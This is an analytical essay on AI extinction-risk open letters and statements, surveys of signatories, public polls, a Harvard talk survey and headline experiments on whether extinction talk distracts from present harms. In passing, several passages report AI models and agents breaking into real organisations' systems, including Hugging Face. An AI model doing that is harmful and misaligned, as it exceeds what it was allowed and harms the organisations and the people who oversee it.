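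Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, went through the same statement clause by clause and objected to its ambiguity. He suspected that readers would take a clause about buying time "to address emerging risks" to mean models that break into other companies' systems, while many signatories had in mind machines that might replace humanity. He also compared the opening, which offers a "dramatically better future" that is not guaranteed, to engineers praising the better commutes a bridge might bring while disagreeing about whether it will collapse. Soares still called the statement progress. Zvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it, because a word like "stop" would have driven many signatories away.

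Zvi and Soares are both right about the wording, but they judge it by different standards. Zvi wanted a text that would influence the White House, while Soares wanted one that showed the public how worried the signatories were. A joint statement is poorly suited to Soares's aim because it can be no stronger than its most cautious important signatory will accept. The signatories' employers also had a say in this one. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement therefore partly reflects what the companies were comfortable with their staff signing.

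Seventy signatories added comments, which show how much people who signed the same statement disagreed. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good, but that a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Dylan Moore, who works on robots at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down meant moving more research into safety, not doing research more slowly. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded from such comments that the signatories didn't agree.

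Jacob Coxon also signed but left no comment, so readers of the list could not tell that he was more alarmed than Hadfield. Six weeks later he resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives.

### Why people signed the pause letter

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signatories of the 2023 letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The respondents lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

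Struckman and Kupiec report that almost none of the signatories they studied had much hope of a six-month pause, and some thought it was the wrong request. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. A large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe.

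The signatories wanted attention from companies, governments or the public. Some had companies in mind, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of brain science, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others wanted to reach governments. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in new situations, would have been happy with public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

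Most of them worried about problems that were already happening or seemed close. They disliked that companies release systems nobody understands, which Winfield called "just bad engineering". He asked the interviewers to imagine a railway run on the motto "move fast and break things". Most respondents mentioned job losses. Others talked about convincing falsehoods, people becoming attached to chatbots, weapons, and a few companies growing more powerful than many countries. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, expected criminals to copy people's voices and stage fake kidnappings for ransom. Winfield was angry about poorly paid content moderators in Kenya, who view traumatic material without psychological support. Very few respondents mentioned the energy AI uses.

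A few shared the letter's concern about extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build powerful AI. Nobody in the study wanted to leave AI entirely to the free market. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, wanted inspectors to examine training data without stopping any company's work, while Vardi and two others raised the possibility of controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons.

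Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample was exceptionally small and biased. Only about a quarter of the people they contacted contributed, MIT is overrepresented, and signatories with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. They wrote the paper for a university course and don't say how many people made up their "large majority". The paper can't show what proportion of all the signatories feared extinction. But it does refute the assumption that everyone who signs a letter believes it, since that takes only a few clear cases and Struckman and Kupiec found more.

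Signatories who did not envision an apocalypse had not necessarily ruled one out. Vardi refused to say whether doomsday was coming, but said people had to deal first with the "clear and present danger". Rosman, who was mostly worried about misuse, thought people might someday get only one chance to make a system safe.

Rosman also explained how somebody can sign a letter that includes claims they reject. "You weigh it up," he said, and he signed because on average he agreed. A longer, more specific text therefore doesn't necessarily tell readers more about its signatories. The pause letter covers propaganda, jobs, regulation and loss of control, so a signature doesn't show which of these persuaded the signatory. The extinction statement makes only one claim, which its signatories presumably accept, but the claim is vague.

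### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The pause letter's first footnote supports a sentence about the "profound risks" of AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence". It lists books by Nick Bostrom, Russell and Max Tegmark, as well as "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. The paper compares these models to parrots because they string words together without understanding them. Its authors had not signed the letter and were angry that it cited their work.

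In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded on 31 March to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for an AI pause. They argued that the harms of "so-called AI" are real and present, and come from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They were not surprised that the institute had written such a letter, but were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it (extract in Axbom, 2023).

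Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter presented a story about AI that benefited the institute's supporters. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, objected that AI doesn't need human-level intelligence to worsen threats such as nuclear war. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accepted that misinformation, job losses and safety were real risks, but not in the way the letter implied.

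Tegmark replied that citing someone means claiming their support only for the sentence in question, not for the whole letter, and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. The letter also cited work by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who defended its attention to unlikely disasters. The Future of Life Institute answered common questions in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), but warned that the answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. The signatories therefore had no common reply, which is unsurprising if their reasons for signing varied as much as Struckman and Kupiec found.

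Tegmark is right about the normal rule for citations, but that rule doesn't fully answer the complaint. The footnoted sentence is about systems with "human-competitive intelligence", a description that Gebru and her co-authors rejected. They were right that the footnote made agreement among researchers look wider than it was, though their dismay at the signatories was partly misplaced. Winfield had much the same complaint as Gebru about badly treated workers, and he signed the letter because he hoped it would get regulators to act, but the headlines about Musk and the end of civilisation mentioned neither fact.

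### What a list of names can show

A reader can usually infer that a signatory thought it better to publish the text than not. This is useful to know when the subject is one that respectable people avoid. Before May 2023, many outsiders assumed that only eccentrics took extinction from AI seriously, and the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories showed that they were wrong. The list did not show how likely the signatories thought extinction was, or whether most experts agreed with them.

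A list of signatories also omits the people who refused to sign. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI developers to stop work together when tests reveal danger, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey was small, but it shows that 7% did not agree. The pause letter has no such figure because nobody knows how many people the institute asked to sign.

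The researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of employees at each company had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by dividing each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. These figures don't show that everyone else disagreed. Some hadn't heard of the statement yet, others may have disliked its politics or feared for their careers, and LinkedIn includes many employees who don't work on models. The differences between companies may also reflect where the organisers had friends, or which employer was more relaxed about staff signing.

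A signature is stronger evidence when the signatory risks something by signing. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, and he was back within days. A commenter on Zvi's post cited this as an example of how an employee letter can work, because it put pressure on the people in charge. "Pacing the Frontier" contained no such threat, and Anthropic employees who signed it were publicly agreeing with their chief executive. Academics risked even less by signing the 2023 pause letter, though Russell and Bengio put their reputations behind it.

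Opponents can collect signatures too. Willison describes a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That letter appeared only days before "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic did not sign the open-weight letter and published its own position instead. Someone who read only one of the two letters could have mistaken one side's framing for a consensus.

### When officials used the texts

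Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out that she used its exact words, "risk of extinction from AI". She used the warning to support her proposal for an international panel of experts on AI, like the one that assesses climate research. Her speech is clear evidence that the statement reached her, but not that it changed European law. The Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years before any of the four texts.

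Bareis and colleagues argue more broadly that the story of catastrophic AI has already shaped policy. They cite Bengio's appointment to lead work on the EU's code of practice for AI, and a California bill on catastrophic risks that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft and the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill shows that the Center influenced legislators, but through drafting and lobbying, which it could have done without a signed statement. Their American examples are less convincing, because they credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to move extinction risk to the centre of American policy, although he is one of the best-known opponents of the idea.

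The extinction statement probably made the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park easier to justify, though there is little reason to think Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, would have cancelled the summit otherwise. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement came out and announced the summit eight days after it. He also wanted Britain to lead on AI. He quoted the statement in full in a speech the week before the summit opened, long after he had decided to hold it, and added that people need not lose sleep over the danger yet. The Bletchley Declaration, signed by 28 countries and the European Union, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction or any open letter.

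In the clearest American case, a small one, Josh Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, announced on 4 August 2026 that he supported the letter "Pacing the Frontier". In *STATEMENT*, Gottheimer (2026) described how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had hacked real organisations and gave this as his reason for supporting the letter. He also wanted mandatory rules, which the letter does not request. The incidents seem to have worried him, and the letter was something specific he could endorse.

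A month later, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five state legislators asked the laboratories to negotiate a framework for slowing down together and to let outsiders verify it. The statement used the phrase "pace the frontier" but did not mention the employees' letter, which the legislators probably knew of because it had been national news. It cited the same kind of incidents as Gottheimer. The employees had asked the government to prepare for a slowdown, but the legislators thought governments were moving too slowly and asked the companies to start one.

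The executives' own calls for slower development are the weakest evidence that the letter had an effect. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the idea. In November Amodei titled his next essay on the subject *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But he had signed the letter himself, and Axios reports that Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause on 4 June, almost eight weeks before the letter appeared. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, traces the argument that the world lacked tools to "deliberately pace" AI to research Anthropic published the same month, so the employees may well have taken the phrase from the company. A Google researcher who signed in July noted that Hassabis had already supported the ability to slow down.

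The letter could still have influenced the executives by showing them that their rivals' staff were worried too, which none of them could have been sure of before. Each company had said it could not slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to create what he called "common knowledge" of the possible need to coordinate. After 28 July, Altman and Amodei both knew that hundreds of the other's employees wanted the option of a slowdown, and each knew that the other knew it. That may have made it less risky for them to speak in September, but by then the public had also learned of further break-ins by AI agents.

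## What popular books, talks and articles do to their audiences

Most people who hear warnings about AI are ordinary readers, listeners and viewers rather than legislators or executives, and they can respond in at least four ways. Suppose a nurse hears an interview about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She may now think of AI when somebody asks her what could end the human race (awareness). She may raise her estimate of the chance that it will from 5% to 15% (estimated probability). She may start to worry about it more than about her rent (priority). Or she may join a march or vote for a different candidate (action). None of these guarantees the next. Researchers have often measured awareness and estimated probability, but rarely priority and almost never action.

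### Articles and videos

In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that publicises extinction risks, tested whether news reports changed people's awareness and estimates of these risks. It recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through Prolific, a research recruitment website, and ran ten surveys of 50 people. Everyone in each survey read the same article or watched the same video about AI and extinction, and answered the same questions before and after.

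To measure awareness, the Observatory asked people to list the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. More than 90% left out AI the first time and named dangers such as climate change, asteroids and pandemics. After reading an article or watching a video, an average of 40% added AI or moved it up their list, though the share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the piece. People's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles.

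Before reading anything, people gave AI an average of about one chance in seven of ending the human race, higher than Toby Ord's one in ten, but hardly any of them had thought of it until asked. Their number probably reflects vague unease rather than a forecast. The list of three events is also a weak test the second time, because people who have just read an article about AI and extinction can guess what the researchers have in mind. Even so, an average of 60% neither added AI to their list nor moved it up.

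In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the test with 350 Americans and seven news items. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time* raised the average estimated probability the most, by 11 percentage points, while another *Time* article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive. Over 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time*. Only 55% and 62% of the two Fox News groups trusted Fox, and its items raised awareness the least. The Observatory may be right, but the outlets supplied different pieces, so nobody can separate the effect of the outlet from the effect of the content. Trust in *Time* can't explain why one of its articles raised the estimate so much more than the other. The samples were also small. *The Economist* raised awareness in 52% of its group and CNN in 48%, a difference of two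 people.

The share of people who named AI before seeing any of the items rose from 6.9% in December to 12.3% in April. This is an increase of 78%, not 178% as the Observatory reports. Some of it may come from the change of sample, since only the first study included Dutch people, but news about ChatGPT is still the most likely cause. At least 80% of each group in April had heard of ChatGPT.

### An evening at Harvard

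Nate Soares gave a public talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections, before the audience asked questions. Attendees answered an anonymous survey before and after the event. Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so the speaker helped assess his own talk, but they published enough figures for others to check what follows from them.

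About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 left it unchanged. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and the other eight made no change.

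Chance is unlikely to explain the rise. If the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, 29 or more would have gone up on only about one in 17,000 such evenings. The meaning of the rise is harder to determine.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their average estimate beforehand was three times that of the AI researchers in Katja Grace's survey, and only 16 of the 89 knew little or nothing about the subject. Self-selection doesn't make the rise false, but it limits the result to people who would go to such a talk.

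Half the people in the room are also missing from the results. If these 91 people did not change their estimates on average, the average for the whole room rose by about 3 points instead of 6. To cancel the rise, their estimates would have had to fall by more than 6 points on average. That could have happened if unconvinced people left early, and 40 people did answer only the first survey. But so few of the 89 lowered their estimates that a large fall among the others seems improbable, so it is more certain that the room's average rose than how much it rose.

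Kestin and Soares had no control group and don't list this among their limitations. A control group might have answered the same questions before and after an hour on black holes. Some people in it would have changed their answers anyway, because they were guessing. If people waver equally in both directions, the six whose answers went down at the book event suggest that about six of those whose answers went up were wavering too. That leaves 23 people, or roughly a quarter of the 89, whose answers changed because of the event. This kind of control group would not correct for politeness, though. People who have just listened to a speaker know which answer he would like, and some may have given it. Researchers at the University of Zurich have run headline experiments with random assignment, though mainly to find out whether extinction stories distract people from present harms.

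According to the summary of the Harvard study, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which sounds much larger than 6 points. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median moved up a whole range when the person in the middle crossed a boundary. The share of people who chose 40% or more rose only from 57% to 65%. The finding about newcomers is plausible but rests mostly on those nine people. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the talk, when people it had surprised might well have decided that they had known little beforehand.

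Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Agreement is a poor measure of how much priority people give the risk, because they don't have to give up another concern to agree.

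### What national polls ask

In October 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, with a margin of error of 3.1 points (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity.

Several pollsters asked similar questions the following year. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Public First polled 2,064 adults for POLITICO in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the result abroad. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out at the end of September.

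| Poll | When | What people said | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% | Estimated probability |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Estimated probability |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | AI is one of my top two issues | 6% | Priority |
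| Public First for POLITICO | September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% | Estimated probability |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | I am concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | A mixture of probability and worry |

The 53% and 73% in the table come from different questions, so they don't show a rise. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could call that a moderate risk and be very concerned about it, but would not call extinction likely. In the POLITICO poll, 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain and 20% saw a significant risk, a total of 37%. SmarterArticles writes that the September warnings "did move the numbers", but supports this with a new question, not a repeated one. Quinnipiac did repeat a question, and found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily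 lives in September, compared with 55% in March. That share had barely changed over six months of break-ins and warnings. It had been 44% in April 2025, according to the March poll (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

The gap between 53% and 27% is harder to explain, because both questions are about what is likely. Registered voters differ somewhat from all adults, though probably not by that much. Other answers to the Yahoo survey may help explain the gap. Of those surveyed, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025), so at least 24% must have said both. These answers do not strictly contradict each other, since a machine could be out of control without being more intelligent than us. But many people seem to have agreed with each statement because it sounded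 plausible, rather than choosing between forecasts.

When pollsters make people choose, more usually worry about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI doing so. Most people also want milder measures than those proposed in the strongest warnings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but want to slow development rather than stop it. In an October poll described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast and eight in ten wanted it kept under human control.

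### How a majority can agree with a claim and rank it last

The Argument's poll is the most informative of these because the pollsters asked the same voters how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction and which issues mattered most to them. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not list AI among their top two issues, while about 2% expected extinction and did list it. So roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction listed AI, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Both ratios are approximate because of rounding, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter treated it as an important issue.

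AI also ranks low outside the United States. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand protection from AI's risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet in various polls, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

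Extinction ranks low even among worries about technology. In a 2026 YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, but 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about its effect on privacy and 79% about its effect on children's development. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) found that 66% were highly worried about AI giving people inaccurate information, 57% about the loss of human connection and 56% about jobs.

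Most of this is reasonable. A respondent can agree with twenty statements in a row without choosing between them, but someone who may name only two issues has to leave out other concerns they also hold. The extinction questions also rarely include a date, while rent is due every month. A voter in San Francisco can think a major earthquake is likely, and even dread it, but still choose a mayor based on housing policy because they expect the mayor to make more difference to rents than to earthquakes.

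Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters as long as they see no effect on their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Americans told pollsters for years that they opposed ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but the issue hurt Republicans only after the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI a priority. If they are right, the 6% is a poor guide to what voters would do after a serious accident. It may already be out of date, since the poll predates the summer's break-ins.

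SmarterArticles offers weaker evidence of public indifference. It notes that AI was not among the sixteen national worries Gallup asked Americans about in March 2026. But respondents couldn't pick a worry that Gallup hadn't listed, so AI's absence reflects Gallup's priorities rather than the public's.

### Which messages make people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out which warnings would lead people to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as very important.

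Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Existential risk scored lowest of the six themes, below inequality and mental health, and came last or second to last in most groups. It did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, who placed it fourth. The result is more believable because it disappointed Trippenbach and colleagues, who are worried about extinction themselves and admit that warnings of mortal danger first moved them to act.

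The method only ranks messages against one another, so one of the six themes had to come last even if all of them worked well. Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one matters a lot. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. An average can also hide a small group of enthusiasts. A campaign may get more from a message that strongly moves one person in a hundred than from one that mildly appeals to everybody, particularly if it needs organisers more than voters.

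Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction do badly with the public because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes dramatic, and respond best to things they can relate to their own lives. The last reason fits their results better than the first, since they also report that news of teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots attracted far more searches than "AI extinction" ever had. Those stories are about death too, but parents can imagine them happening at home. Searches for "AI regulation" had stayed close to zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and rose only when the suicides were in the news in late August 2025.

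People search without a researcher asking them to, but a search is a very small action. Choosing a message in a paid survey is only a stated preference, and the message test did not follow anyone to see whether they signed a petition. There are only a few counts of larger actions. About 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in February 2026, in what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. This number is not an exact measure of the gap between belief and behaviour, although SmarterArticles treats it as one by setting it beside the American polls. The march was in London, so it can't measure what Americans do, and it took place months before the warnings of September. The Statement on Superintelligence has 134,000 signatures, but signing is much easier than marching. Both numbers seem too small for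 a public in which most people expect to be wiped out and think they can prevent it.

### How long the effects last

The Observatory and the Harvard researchers questioned participants again immediately after the article, video or talk. In the summary of its first study, the Observatory cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect persists. That would reduce the 6.8-point rise to about 3.4 points, but the Observatory didn't follow up with its participants to check.

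National polls cover longer periods, although they can't isolate the effect of any one book or article. In April 2023, shortly after the pause letter, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. By the end of 2024, only 36% were concerned about AI, according to MarketingProfs, which reported a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults. Sample size alone can't explain a ten-point fall, but the 2023 question came at the end of a short poll about AI, and the earlier questions could have affected the answers. A fall this large in less than two years fits badly with Alvin Weinberg's remark about how hard it is to "unscare" people, although YouGov reported that concern rose again during 2025.

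General unease about AI has been more persistent. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. People come across AI at work and on their phones every week, so their unease doesn't depend on new warnings. The share predicting fewer jobs over the next twenty years has continued to grow, from 64% in 2024 to 71%.

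The renewed fear of extinction has also divided people politically. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. Another poll that month, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Both groups lived through the same three years of books, open letters and escaped agents, and it's unclear from the polls whether liberals heard more of the warnings or were readier to believe them.

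## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

Suppose the police arrest a man because face-recognition software mistook him for someone else. He wants his legislators to restrict the software, but they have spent the year holding hearings on superintelligence. If they would otherwise have dealt with his problem, the warnings about extinction have left him worse off, whether or not they are correct.

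Critics of the warnings often say that this happens. The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to AI extinction reduces attention to immediate harms, meaning damage AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job loss. It is a claim about cause and effect, so showing that extinction gets a lot of attention, or even more than it deserves, is not enough. Immediate harms have to get less attention than they would have got without the warnings. The hypothesis also combines three claims:

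1. People who hear about extinction become less concerned about immediate harms.
2. News organisations that cover extinction give less coverage to immediate harms.
3. Governments and funders that take up extinction do less about immediate harms, in money or in law.

Talk of extinction could draw one group's attention away from present harms without affecting another's. For example, a parliamentary committee might forget about wrongful arrests while voters worried about them as much as ever.

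### The critics' case

In June 2023, four weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race one another, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. They also argued that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and rules.

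Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", make a fuller case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers out of wages. They argue that AI companies publish poor research that leads regulators to concentrate on imaginary scenarios. Their examples are a Microsoft paper that claimed to find signs of general intelligence in GPT-4, and OpenAI's reports on the model. They also call the voluntary commitments that executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023 "toothless", and say the commitments hinted at an apocalypse instead of emphasising real harms. Hanna and Bender show that the harms are real, but not that Biden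 would have obtained stronger promises about housing or wages if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Critics were still making this charge in May 2026, when Bender told the BBC that companies were saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Her accusation concerns the companies' motives as well as the effect of what they say, and a company could try to distract people and fail. Writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take a milder position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They accept that long-term risks deserve to be taken seriously, but think that extreme positions, whether hopeful or fearful, undermine effective regulation.

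The story of a threat to civilisation might distract people because it is so easy to tell. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) is based on interviews in the summer of 2020 with 25 scholars from fields that included computing, literature and education. One scholar said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom make the danger from superintelligence very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. The scholars disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, but agreed that the subject drew attention away from other things.

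Chubb and colleagues point out that they studied what experts believe about the dominant stories, not the stories themselves. Some of what the experts said also does not fit the distraction hypothesis well. The experts counted surveillance and the loss of privacy, both immediate harms, among the stories that already dominate. Many of the stories they said were missing were about modest benefits, such as AI's uses in farming and sorting the post. If the experts were right, talk of superintelligence may draw attention away from these benefits as well as from present harms.

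### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about individual concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording what they would test before they collected data. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

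Each study had four groups. One read five headlines about extinction, another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits, each with a few lines of text. The fourth group read none. Hoes and Gilardi created the headlines by having ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

In Study 1, participants rated how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various problems, which Hoes and Gilardi call capability. The researchers realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (whether something would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). In Study 3 they asked about all three.

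The table gives the average change in people's ratings after they read the extinction headlines, with the adjusted p-value in brackets. An ordinary p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by luck if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four would probably have met that standard by luck even if all of them were false. The adjustment corrects for this.

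| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability, existential risks (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability, immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, immediate harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
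| Impact, immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings for those harms should have fallen. In Study 1, people instead rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, perhaps because their worry about catastrophe had spread to these harms, though the evidence for this was weaker in Study 3.

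The only fall was in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to dismiss the result. But Study 3, which was larger, found a small rise. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the true effect in Study 3 could be anywhere from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two studies gives a tiny fall of about 0.15 points. Study 3 had no British participants and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one of each kind, and either change might explain the difference.

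Even a real fall in perceived impact might not mean that people were distracted. Somebody who has just read five headlines about the end of humanity may rate job losses a 7 instead of an 8 because they are now comparing them with something much worse, yet still want the government to do as much about job losses as before. In Study 3, all four groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and roughly as serious. This fits the national polls, in which extinction ranks low among people's worries about AI.

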